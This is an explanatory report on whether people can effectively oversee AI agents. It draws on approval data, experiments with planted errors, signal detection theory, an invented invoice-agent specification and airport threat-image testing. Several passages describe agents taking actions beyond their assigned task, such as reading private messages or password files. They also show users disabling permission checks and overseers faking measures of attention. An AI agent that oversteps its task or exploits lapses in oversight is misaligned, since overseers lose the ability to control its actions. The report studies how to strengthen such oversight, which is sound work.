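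Reviewing afterwards works only if the reviewer notices the error and can still reverse it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors from the output alone and therefore need to supervise while the agent is working. Some actions, such as the traveller's email to her client, also cannot be reversed. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its customers' agents' actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions would take four irreversible ones on average.

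### What users do with the controls

When Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent next stops.

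Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but by monitoring and stepping in rather than approving actions. This is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting make it less reassuring. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption shows that somebody was there, but not that they prevented any harm. Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns took more than 45 minutes.

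An independent dataset suggests that users make most corrections after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they responded to its work by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Correcting work afterwards suits code much better than it would suit payments, because a developer can usually change code before anyone uses it.

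Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. A plan gives users a better chance to think, because it comes less often and describes the whole job. But users may also reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

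Users report similar behaviour. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

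People who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference too small to mean much. Even if the code is perfect, the agent may have read a file of passwords while writing it, which a code review would not reveal.

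The same survey gives reason to doubt that the AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias will lead to closer review. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavy users hearing about more incidents probably doesn't fully explain it.

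Much less is known about agents that do office work. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions its customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex ones. Its model made these estimates from limited context and tended to count human involvement where there was none. The lower figure for complex tasks is still worrying, because errors in them are usually harder to find.

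Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the approval figures support this argument. The figures don't show that the alternative, monitoring by experienced users, catches more harmful actions.

### Experiments on catching errors

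Usage data cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many harmful actions went unnoticed. Researchers can measure the rate by planting errors. Anthropic did this with permission requests, and Yan did it with a simulated day of errands. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) hid defects in an agent's code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked people to check answers that an agent had found on the web.

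| Experiment | Participants | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among ordinary requests | 14% |
| Yan | 113 people from outside the software industry | 7 actions beyond the assigned task, out of 18 | 60% when approving each action |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with at least basic Python | A hidden defect in 2 of 6 programs | 28% in the first round, 51% in the second |
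| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 employees of a technology firm | 4 wrong answers out of 8 | 54% |

These rates depend as much on the planted errors as on the people. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.

Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through the session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by an AI model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check had let through, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

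The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may explain part of their poor result. Anthropic published the test to justify making the automatic check the default, but did not report a false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the check is better than constant requests but notes that it still misses 11%.

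Yan's participants supervised an agent that handled email, an airport trip and purchases. Every request described the action in plain language. One group reviewed every action, a second saw only the actions that an AI model forwarded to them, and a third group began by writing standing rules such as "never spend money". The group that reviewed every action took about eight seconds per action, blocked 60% of the excessive actions and refused about 6% of the necessary ones.

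The standing rules were supposed to give people more control, but the group that used them blocked only 40% of excessive actions. Its members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when the agent asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as excessive, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Letting the agent read private messages is harder to defend. In the standing-rules group, 74% of those asked allowed it, compared with 35% in the group asked to approve every action. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable.

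### Where checking breaks down

The coding experiment shows in more detail how people miss errors. In one task, the agent wrote a program to add up a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. It passed the built-in check, and rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the problem at once, because the balance should have been zero.

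In 65 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect, participants did more than the required check. But they examined something relevant to the task in only 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35, and recognised it in 30. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant, much as Strayer's drivers looked at billboards without taking them in. Participants fixed 28 defects, two of them without a targeted test.

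In 79% of the cases where participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the program met all requirements at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A deployer would therefore do better to choose overseers for their programming skill than for their familiarity with agents.

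Feedback may help too. After the first round, participants saw how their first three programs had done, and in the second round they fixed nearly twice as many defects. Their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

Better explanations helped only slightly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared an agent's ordinary log with a display they had designed to make checking easier. The display listed the task's requirements, showed whether the agent had met each one, and linked to the evidence. Participants' overall accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display. The averages reported for each kind of answer imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one. The gain came entirely from correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the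 log and none with the new display.

When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display than with the log, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect the green ticks beside the requirements caused this, because a tick appeared whenever the agent judged that it had met a requirement, even if it was wrong. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a modest benefit from the new display. But a provider could not assume that a clearer explanation makes oversight more effective, and users' satisfaction with the explanation would be poor evidence that it does.

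*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. This criticism applies to all four experiments. People might be more careful with their own money or files, or less careful during routine work when nobody is watching.

### Six candidate proxies

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "oversight": how well people think they checked, what they visibly did, and whether they dealt with the error. A rule that measures either of the first two uses a proxy for the third. The table compares six measures a regulator might use.

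| Measure | What it tracks | How an overseer could fake it | Closest vehicle counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per approval | Whether there was time to read the request | Wait before clicking | Gaze: how long the driver looks at the road |
| Evidence opened | Whether the relevant material was on the screen | Open it and close it again | Gaze: where the driver looks |
| Rejection rate | How often the overseer says no | Reject a few requests at random | Hands: an occasional nudge of the wheel |
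| Response time to alerts | Whether someone is available | Click "seen" without reading, or have a script do it | Response to a warning |
| Comprehension questions | Whether the overseer understood the request | Ask another AI model for the answers | None in the rules; Strayer's surprise memory test is similar |
| Seeded faults caught | Whether the overseer stops wrong actions | Learn to recognise the planted ones, or reject everything | None for drivers; the ADDW spot check stages lapses to test the car |

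**Time spent per approval** is easy to record and most useful when it is very short. Nobody can read a 60-word request in two seconds, so many two-second approvals of such requests are strong evidence that the overseer isn't reading them. A long time is weak evidence that they read the request, since they may have stepped away. In the coding experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

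Keyboard activity would be a worse measure. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who treated typing as a sign of attention would have rated them as more attentive when they missed the defect. Eye movements, which car regulators rely on, did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

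**Opening the evidence** is a little closer to real checking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what the agent has changed, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. But those who consulted documentation were more likely to let the agent read secret files without close review. Someone would therefore have to work out which evidence matters for each type of action, such as the fare conditions for a ticket purchase, and the rule would have to name it.

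**The rejection rate** is the easiest of the six to misread. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. An overseer who reads everything and refuses exactly those ten has a rejection rate of 1%. Another who refuses 30 requests at random has a rate of 3% but stops an average of only 0.3 harmful requests. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code therefore doesn't show which kind of overseer produced it, and only Anthropic's planted command suggests an answer.

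**Response time to alerts** can be compared directly with the reaction time budget. But if only speed counts, people can learn to respond without paying attention, as with the Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the wheel within seconds. An alert's effect may also wear off quickly. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous program had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct program came between the failure and the defect. The second result comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak at best.

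**Comprehension questions** need a right answer. Asking overseers whether they understand the agent reveals little. In Salerno's survey, 73% of practitioners said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% sometimes doubted that the agents did what they claimed. It would be better to ask the traveller what day the new flight leaves. To answer, she has to look at the one detail that is wrong, though she could still copy the date without remembering when her meeting is. Questions also take time, and asking one with every request would bring back the fatigue that makes people click without reading.

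Of the six measures, only **seeded faults** show whether the overseer stops wrong actions. As with the ADDW spot check, the result means little without a false-alarm rate. It also depends heavily on who chooses the faults. Results ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a provider could make the same overseers look negligent or reliable by choosing different tasks.

Planting faults also changes the behaviour being measured. If people look harder after a recent failure, an overseer who encounters a planted fault every hour will be more alert than one who encounters a real fault twice a year. The extra alertness is useful while the planting continues, but a one-afternoon test would overstate how well the same person supervises in an ordinary month.

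### Presence and effective supervision

Response times, approval times and rejection rates measure whether an overseer is present. They can reveal that nobody is supervising, but an overseer can score well on all three and still miss every harmful action. A record that the overseer opened the evidence shows slightly more, because it confirms that they had the means to judge. Comprehension questions test understanding, which an overseer needs but may not act on. In four cases in the coding experiment, participants recognised the defect and still failed to fix it. Only counting the seeded faults an overseer catches, along with their false alarms, measures effective supervision, and it does so only for the kinds of fault that were seeded.

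Measures of presence are still useful because software can record them for every action, whereas seeded faults provide only occasional samples. A deployer can also use seeded faults to test whether measures of presence indicate how well overseers catch errors. If overseers who approve a payment in under five seconds miss most of the seeded faults, and those who take 20 seconds catch most of them, an inspector can use approval time as evidence of how well people supervise that task. Approval time isn't useful evidence if both groups miss faults at the same rate.

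## A worked specification and test for supervising an AI agent

Deliberately planted faults can show whether an overseer stops wrong actions, but a rule must also set the number of faults, the number of overseers tested and the passing score. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of the AI Act's oversight duty to fall between a checklist and an experiment.

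A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick. Examples include whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much. An auditor could probably complete such a list in a day, but a firm could pass every item with an overseer who approves everything. A longer list would not solve this, and the skills, training and working hours it could cover have no natural limit.

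In an experiment, overseers supervise the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice faulty outputs and step in. This comes much closer to the law's purpose. But it requires people who can design and interpret such studies, and the results may not apply in another workplace. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

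Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that means little, such as "training completed: yes", and then no experiment would follow. It seems better to choose the method for each requirement. An inspector can check a stop button directly, but measuring how many errors people catch takes an experiment. The researchers also warn that without testable standards, a firm can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. Setting a pass mark in advance makes that harder.

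### Ability and willingness to stop

An overseer can make two kinds of mistake: approving a faulty action or stopping a sound one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight using signal detection theory. According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, the theory separates how well a person can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they want before they respond. A simple score mixes the two.

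Suppose an overseer stops 90% of faulty payments and 5% of sound ones. In the simplest version of the theory, every payment gives her some amount of evidence that it is faulty. The evidence from sound payments forms one bell curve and the evidence from faulty payments forms another, equally wide but further along. She stops a payment when the evidence passes her threshold. The distance between the curves, called d′, measures her ability:

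d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so her d′ is 1.282 − (−1.645), or about 2.93. The table shows what happens if her ability stays the same and only her threshold changes. The last column assumes that one payment in 1,000 is harmful.

| Sound payments she stops | Faulty payments she stops | Share of her stops that are justified |
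|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 30% |

She is equally able in all four rows.

In the second row, the overseer stops 90% of harmful payments and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 payments, she stops 0.9 harmful ones on average and about 50 sound ones, so under 2% of her stops are justified. Her stops may still be worthwhile. If a false stop costs a €10 phone call and a harmful payment costs €10,000, the 55 or so false stops for each harmful payment caught cost about €555. But because almost all her stops turn out to be wrong, she may start to demand more evidence before stopping a payment, which would move her to a lower row of the table.

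These figures assume that the two curves are equally wide. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), argues that this assumption does not fit the search for weapons in X-ray images, where the evidence varies more for bags with a threat than for bags without one. With the ratio of widths she reports, an overseer who starts from the same 90% and 5% would still catch 81% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, instead of 73%. Nobody knows whether equal or unequal widths better fit people who check invoices.

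No statistic can determine which row is best. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), on aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment".

A badly designed screen can also cause a low score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection too, and notes that overseers must first be able to notice the relevant cues. A poor interface or too little time can prevent that. If an approval request leaves out the supplier's usual account number, even a careful accountant can't see that the number has changed.

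### An illustrative specification for an invoice agent

**The specification below is an invented example.** A firm has an AI agent that reads invoices, matches them with orders, enters them in the accounts and pays them. It takes 20 actions a minute, and about one in 20 is a payment or a change to a supplier's bank details. Four accountants take turns overseeing it. The AI Act's oversight duties would not normally cover such an agent, so the firm might adopt the specification by choice or because its insurer requires it.

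| Part | Requirement | Vehicle rule it borrows from |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agent pays invoices of up to €20,000 to suppliers in the firm's register, and the software blocks all other payments | Regulation 171: the maker declares the system's limits |
| Running condition | The agent acts only while an overseer is signed in and has answered a request within the last five minutes | Regulation 171: the car may not steer unless it can monitor the driver |
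| Approval | Every payment and change of bank details waits for a yes, and each yes covers one action | Regulation 171: driver-confirmed manoeuvres |
| Measured quantity | The share of seeded faulty payments each overseer stops, and the share of sound payments she stops by mistake | ADDW spot check: staged lapses; Euro NCAP: false-alarm rates |
| Reaction time budget | The software holds each approved payment for ten minutes before sending it to the bank | Regulation 171: the controllability clause |
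| Pass rule | Each overseer stops at least 45 of 46 seeded faults and at most 14 of 450 sound payments | ADDW spot check: a fixed pass rule; Euro NCAP: random choice of test items |
| Escalation | Reminder with sound after two minutes, a deputy after four, the safe state after six | Regulation 171: escalating warnings |
| Safe state | The agent starts nothing new, the software freezes held payments, and the accounts match the bank's records | Regulation 171: the automatic stop |
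| Lockout | After two unanswered escalations in a day, only a manager can restart the agent | Regulation 171: the block after repeated automatic stops |
| Changes | A new model, tool or set of instructions requires a new test | Regulation 171: approval tied to a software version |

An inspector could check most of these parts without judging anyone's attention. She tests the scope by ordering the agent to pay a supplier outside the register, and the running condition by signing the overseer out. She tests the safe state by triggering a stop at random moments and comparing the accounts with the bank's records. Each check has a clear result, so these parts would suit a checklist, as long as the inspector tries each function instead of just asking whether it exists.

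The running condition shows only that somebody is present, which is why the specification also needs seeded faults.

The escalation times are much longer than a car's because the agent waits for an answer before it pays. A slow reply to an approval request delays a supplier's money but doesn't lose any. Reaction time matters once the overseer has approved the payment. Suppose the bank reports, within a minute of her approval, that the account holder's name doesn't match the supplier's. At least nine minutes of the hold remain before the money leaves. If neither she nor the deputy answers the alert within six minutes, the software freezes the payment, at least three minutes before the hold ends. The firm can therefore derive its time limits from the hazard, and would have to shorten them if it shortened the hold.

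### How much one person can check

The specification assumes that reviewing a payment takes 30 seconds. If the overseer had to approve everything the agent did, each minute of the agent's work would create ten minutes of review (20 actions × 30 seconds). One person can check two actions a minute, or 10% of the total.

One way to reduce the overseer's workload is to gate fewer actions. The specification gates only payments and changes to bank details, which make up 5% of actions, so the overseer gets about one request a minute and is busy half the time. She never sees the other 95%. She will still see a forged invoice when the agent tries to pay it, but she would get no request if the agent emailed one supplier's prices to a competitor. The firm therefore has to decide which actions can do serious harm before it decides which ones to gate.

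The other option is to slow the agent down. At two actions a minute, one person could review every action. But an invoice that takes 20 actions would take ten minutes instead of one, so in a working day of seven and a half hours the agent would process 45 invoices instead of 450. An accountant might do the work as quickly by hand. Slowing every action makes more sense for an agent whose actions are all risky.

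Even the 10% is an upper limit, too high to plan for. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly 30 seconds, an overseer who is busy half the time gets to a new request after 15 seconds on average. If she is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 135 seconds, longer than the specified two minutes before a reminder goes out. As the share of time she is busy approaches 100%, the queue grows without limit.

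False alarms add to the load. At a rate of 5%, the overseer wrongly stops about 22 of the day's 450 payments. If she then spends five minutes on the phone with each supplier, the calls take almost two hours, and she is busy for three-quarters of the day in total.

How much a firm can leave ungated also depends on how well it can predict where the agent will go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If those shares applied to the invoice agent's actions, the first system would occupy almost four people and the second almost three. A provider's accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how many overseers a customer will need.

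### How many seeded faults make a convincing test

An overseer who catches all three faults in a test with three seeded faults could be excellent or just lucky. To show with 95% confidence that she catches more than 90% of faults, the test must be hard enough that someone who catches exactly 90% would pass at most 5% of the time. That person would catch 29 faults in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so the test needs at least 29 faults if the overseer must catch them all. The test can allow a miss if it includes more faults.

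| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | With no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 out of 29 | 45 out of 46 |
| Above 99% | 299 out of 299 | 472 out of 473 |

Allowing one miss is worthwhile. An overseer who catches 99% of faults would pass the first test only 75% of the time, because a single lapse fails her, but she would pass the 46-fault version, which allows one miss, 92% of the time. An overseer who catches 95% would pass that version just 32% of the time, although she is above the required rate. Good overseers can fail because the test requires strong evidence that they meet that rate. The ADDW spot check is lenient by comparison, since a system that catches only 70% of long looks would pass it almost half the time.

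Allowing re-tests would weaken this proof. A person who catches exactly 90% of faults has a 4.8% chance of passing the 46-fault test on one attempt, but about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A rule has to limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark for later ones.

The table also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Trials by the same overseer are not independent when the test is supposed to cover overseers in general. If an accountant misses one altered account number, she may never compare account numbers, in which case she will probably miss the next one too. Similarly, twenty-nine catches by one careful accountant are good evidence about her but very little evidence about her three colleagues.

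Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials each person completes and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. Ten overseers with 30 faults each produce 300 trials. At a modest correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to only about 77 independent trials (300 divided by 3.9), far too few to show a rate of 99%. Adding overseers helps much more than giving each one more faults, which has diminishing returns.

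The firm has only four overseers, so the specification tests each one separately and makes a claim about each, which takes 184 seeded faults in total. If about nine of the day's 450 payments (2%) are seeded faults, the test takes around 20 working days and adds only an hour and a half of reviewing overall. Showing that each overseer catches at least 99% of faults, with no misses allowed, would take 1,196 faults and more than six months. Both versions need little of the overseers' time, and most of the work would be inventing convincing faults.

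Faults, like people, can be too closely related to count as independent tests. Forty-six invoices with the same altered account number would test one skill 46 times. The set of faults should therefore include several kinds, such as a duplicate invoice, a wrong amount or a charge for goods that never arrived. Someone other than the overseers should draw from the set at random.

The firm can measure false alarms on ordinary payments. When an overseer stops one, the phone call to the supplier usually shows whether she was right. If she stops at most 14 of 450 sound payments, the firm can be 95% confident that her false-alarm rate is below 5%, again treating the payments as independent.

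The 90% pass mark could be more cautious. If one in 1,000 of the 112,500 payments a year is harmful, overseers who just reach 90% let through about 11 harmful payments a year, compared with about one at 99%. Yet few people would pass even at 90%. In the experiments with AI agents, participants caught between 14% and 60% of the planted errors. Most of them were not professionals checking their own firm's money, but their results were far below the pass mark. A firm whose accountants fail could make altered bank details more visible, require a phone call before the first payment to any new account, or run an automatic check first. Lowering the pass mark would be easier, so a regulator would have to watch for that.

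### How airports plant threats in real work

Airports have long used seeded faults in daily work because real bombs and guns hardly ever appear in passengers' bags. Many use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real bag and records whether the screener presses the button for a suspected threat. A missed image does no harm because the weapon isn't there, just as a seeded invoice would never reach the bank.

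The EU's detailed aviation-security rules, as published on EUR-Lex in 2015, show what a regulator can specify.

| Airport rule | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Nothing may indicate to screeners that a threat image is coming or on the screen | Planted payments look like real ones and follow no timetable |
| A message tells the screener about each hit or miss, together with the image | The overseer learns at once what she caught or missed |
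| Screeners sign in with a unique identifier, and the system can store individual results for at least 12 months | The firm can calculate each overseer's detection rate |
| Screeners should not see the same complete image of a bag and threat again within 12 months | Each overseer gets new faults |
| Software that clears simple bags automatically may not clear those with planted threats | An automatic check may not remove planted faults before the overseer sees them |

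A firm that copies the final rule should plant faults that resemble those an automatic check lets through. The check would normally catch obvious faults, so an overseer given obvious planted ones would be practising on cases that would rarely reach her.

The EU also regulates who does the testing. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), screeners who operate X-ray machines must pass a standardised test with images of varying difficulty, covering every relevant category of prohibited item. Since January 2026, any institute that certifies screeners for the authority must be independent of the companies that employ them and, apart from some practical tests, of the instructors who train them. This separate test complements the planted images. Screeners whose TIP score falls below a minimum must, at many airports, retrain and pass an image test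 before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

### What the airport results show

Planted threats are a useful test only if screeners who catch them also tend to catch real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, compares screeners' scores on planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The planted-image data cover four years at a European airport, with 728 screeners and 1,199,838 images. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. The analysis grouped results by screener because repeated tests of one person are not independent.

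Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. TIP scores are therefore better for comparing screeners or years than for estimating how many real threats get through. These screeners, who are trained professionals with regular feedback, would also fall short of the 90% in the invoice specification.

The airport data also show how many trials are needed to compare people fairly. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which researchers consider a minimum for rough comparisons. They recommend at least 0.8 where a low score has consequences for the person. Reliability rises with the number of trials. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a test *k* times as long as one with reliability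 *r* has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If accountants varied as screeners do, a score out of 46 would have a reliability of about 0.52. The invoice test could show that somebody exceeds 90%, but the firm should not use it to rank its staff.

Scores at the airport rose over the four years until almost everybody scored near the top, and the images no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. A reliability of 0.9 would have required 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the eighth, which was more than anyone saw. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The researchers advise replacing more of the easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

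Overseers may well recognize planted invoices as tests. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and about a third looked unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The problem affected 65% of images in which the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Planted invoices could have similar flaws, such as a supplier name that nobody in the firm has heard of. An overseer who learned to spot such flaws would score well and might still approve a real forgery.

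Airport systems of this kind also measure detection but not false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid, and the system at this airport did not separate those rejections from false alarms. The invoice firm has an advantage because it can find out why an overseer stopped a payment.

### Why rare faults are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also appears in trained radiologists and security officers. *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that participants in a video surveillance simulation missed about 45% of threats when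 only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats came more often.

Part of the explanation is a change of threshold. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely see a target produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms, as in the lower rows of the table for the overseer. They also look at fewer objects in each image, so their search becomes less thorough.

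Planting faults counteracts this by making faults more common. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues aimed to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags. If the invoice firm plants faults in 2% of payments, and its overseer still catches 90% and wrongly stops 5%, more than a quarter of her stops will hit a real or planted fault, instead of under 2%, which gives her much more reason to keep stopping payments.

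The test result therefore holds only while the fault seeding continues, so the specification should require it permanently. At nine seeded faults a day, shared among four overseers, each overseer would need more than 500 new faults a year.

Seeding is less certain to make people better at telling good from bad. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection rate, but they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. A firm should plant faults to measure its overseers, but adding a second reviewer may be a better way to catch more forged invoices.

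The length of a screening session affects performance less than regulators assumed. EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, probably on the basis of laboratory studies of other tasks. Buser tested screeners in a laboratory for an hour and found no loss of performance, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study with sessions of up to an hour, the detection rate fell over time only when screeners handled many images per minute. For the invoice agent, these results support limiting requests per minute more than limiting shift length, though checking invoices is a different task.

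Buser and colleagues don't think planted images can replace covert tests, because a screener may wrongly assume that a bag is safe after the system notifies her that the planted threat is gone. Planted images also test only the person at the screen. The firm could have an auditor email it a forged invoice from outside, with somebody ready to block the payment. That would test the agent's matching, the supplier register and the automatic checks as well as the accountant, and nothing would identify the invoice as a test.

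## Objections to carrying vehicle-style tests over to AI agents

The invoice agent is an easy case for a vehicle-style test. It does one job, its payments are held until someone answers, and a person can usually find out with a phone call whether a stopped payment was sound. Many agents meet none of these conditions, and some critics doubt that people can oversee such agents at all.

### Many tasks instead of one

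Every driver has to watch a road, so UNECE could define looking away once for all cars. But an office agent may rebook a flight, sort job applications and change a database in one morning, and an overseer who is good at spotting a wrong flight date may be very bad at recognizing a dangerous database command. Even in the coding experiment, where all the tasks involved programming, people's success varied greatly from task to task.

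Langer and colleagues add that different oversight jobs require different abilities. Overseeing a vehicle may require long periods of vigilance, while overseeing hiring or credit decisions may require training in ethical reasoning. A general certificate for "supervising AI agents" would therefore be very weak evidence that someone can do a particular oversight job.

Regulators could instead require a test for each use and risk class. Vehicle rules already do this on a small scale. The European Commission's distraction-warning rule, for example, allows a different eye reference point for heavy lorries and buses. For agents, Nannini and colleagues consider the field the agent works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights it affects. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

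Such a list would also keep the number of tests manageable. An agent may do hundreds of tasks but have only six types of action that can cause serious harm, such as making payments, deleting records or emailing outsiders. With 46 seeded faults for each type, an overseer would face 276 faults. That is a lot for a small firm, but the provider could design the faults once for all its customers, and a firm could switch off the actions it doesn't need.

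Vehicle-style tests work for most uses of AI agents, but not where people disagree about what a fault is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a recruitment system whose provider considers a selection unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair by the provider's measure. But a recruiter may still judge it fair, and EU non-discrimination law has so far relied more on context than on such ratios.

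An inspector could test an overseer by planting a rejection for lacking a certificate that the applicant clearly has. But before she could plant this shortlist and mark the overseer down for accepting it, somebody would have to settle what fairness requires.

### Actions too fast to review

In the invoice example, one person could review at most a tenth of one agent's actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that effective oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another, and that emergency stop switches and rollbacks might not work. A test could then certify supervision that doesn't happen in practice. An overseer might pass it at one request a minute, then spend the rest of the year clicking through requests she has no time to read.

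Sending a reviewer more requests could lead to worse outcomes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares software that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with software that refers five hundred. The second has more oversight but a worse outcome, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

A better answer is to let software decide most cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then approves low-risk ones, and leaves the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has similarly argued that reviewers should see only actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact. The agent has to wait for an answer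 before taking these actions, so its speed doesn't matter.

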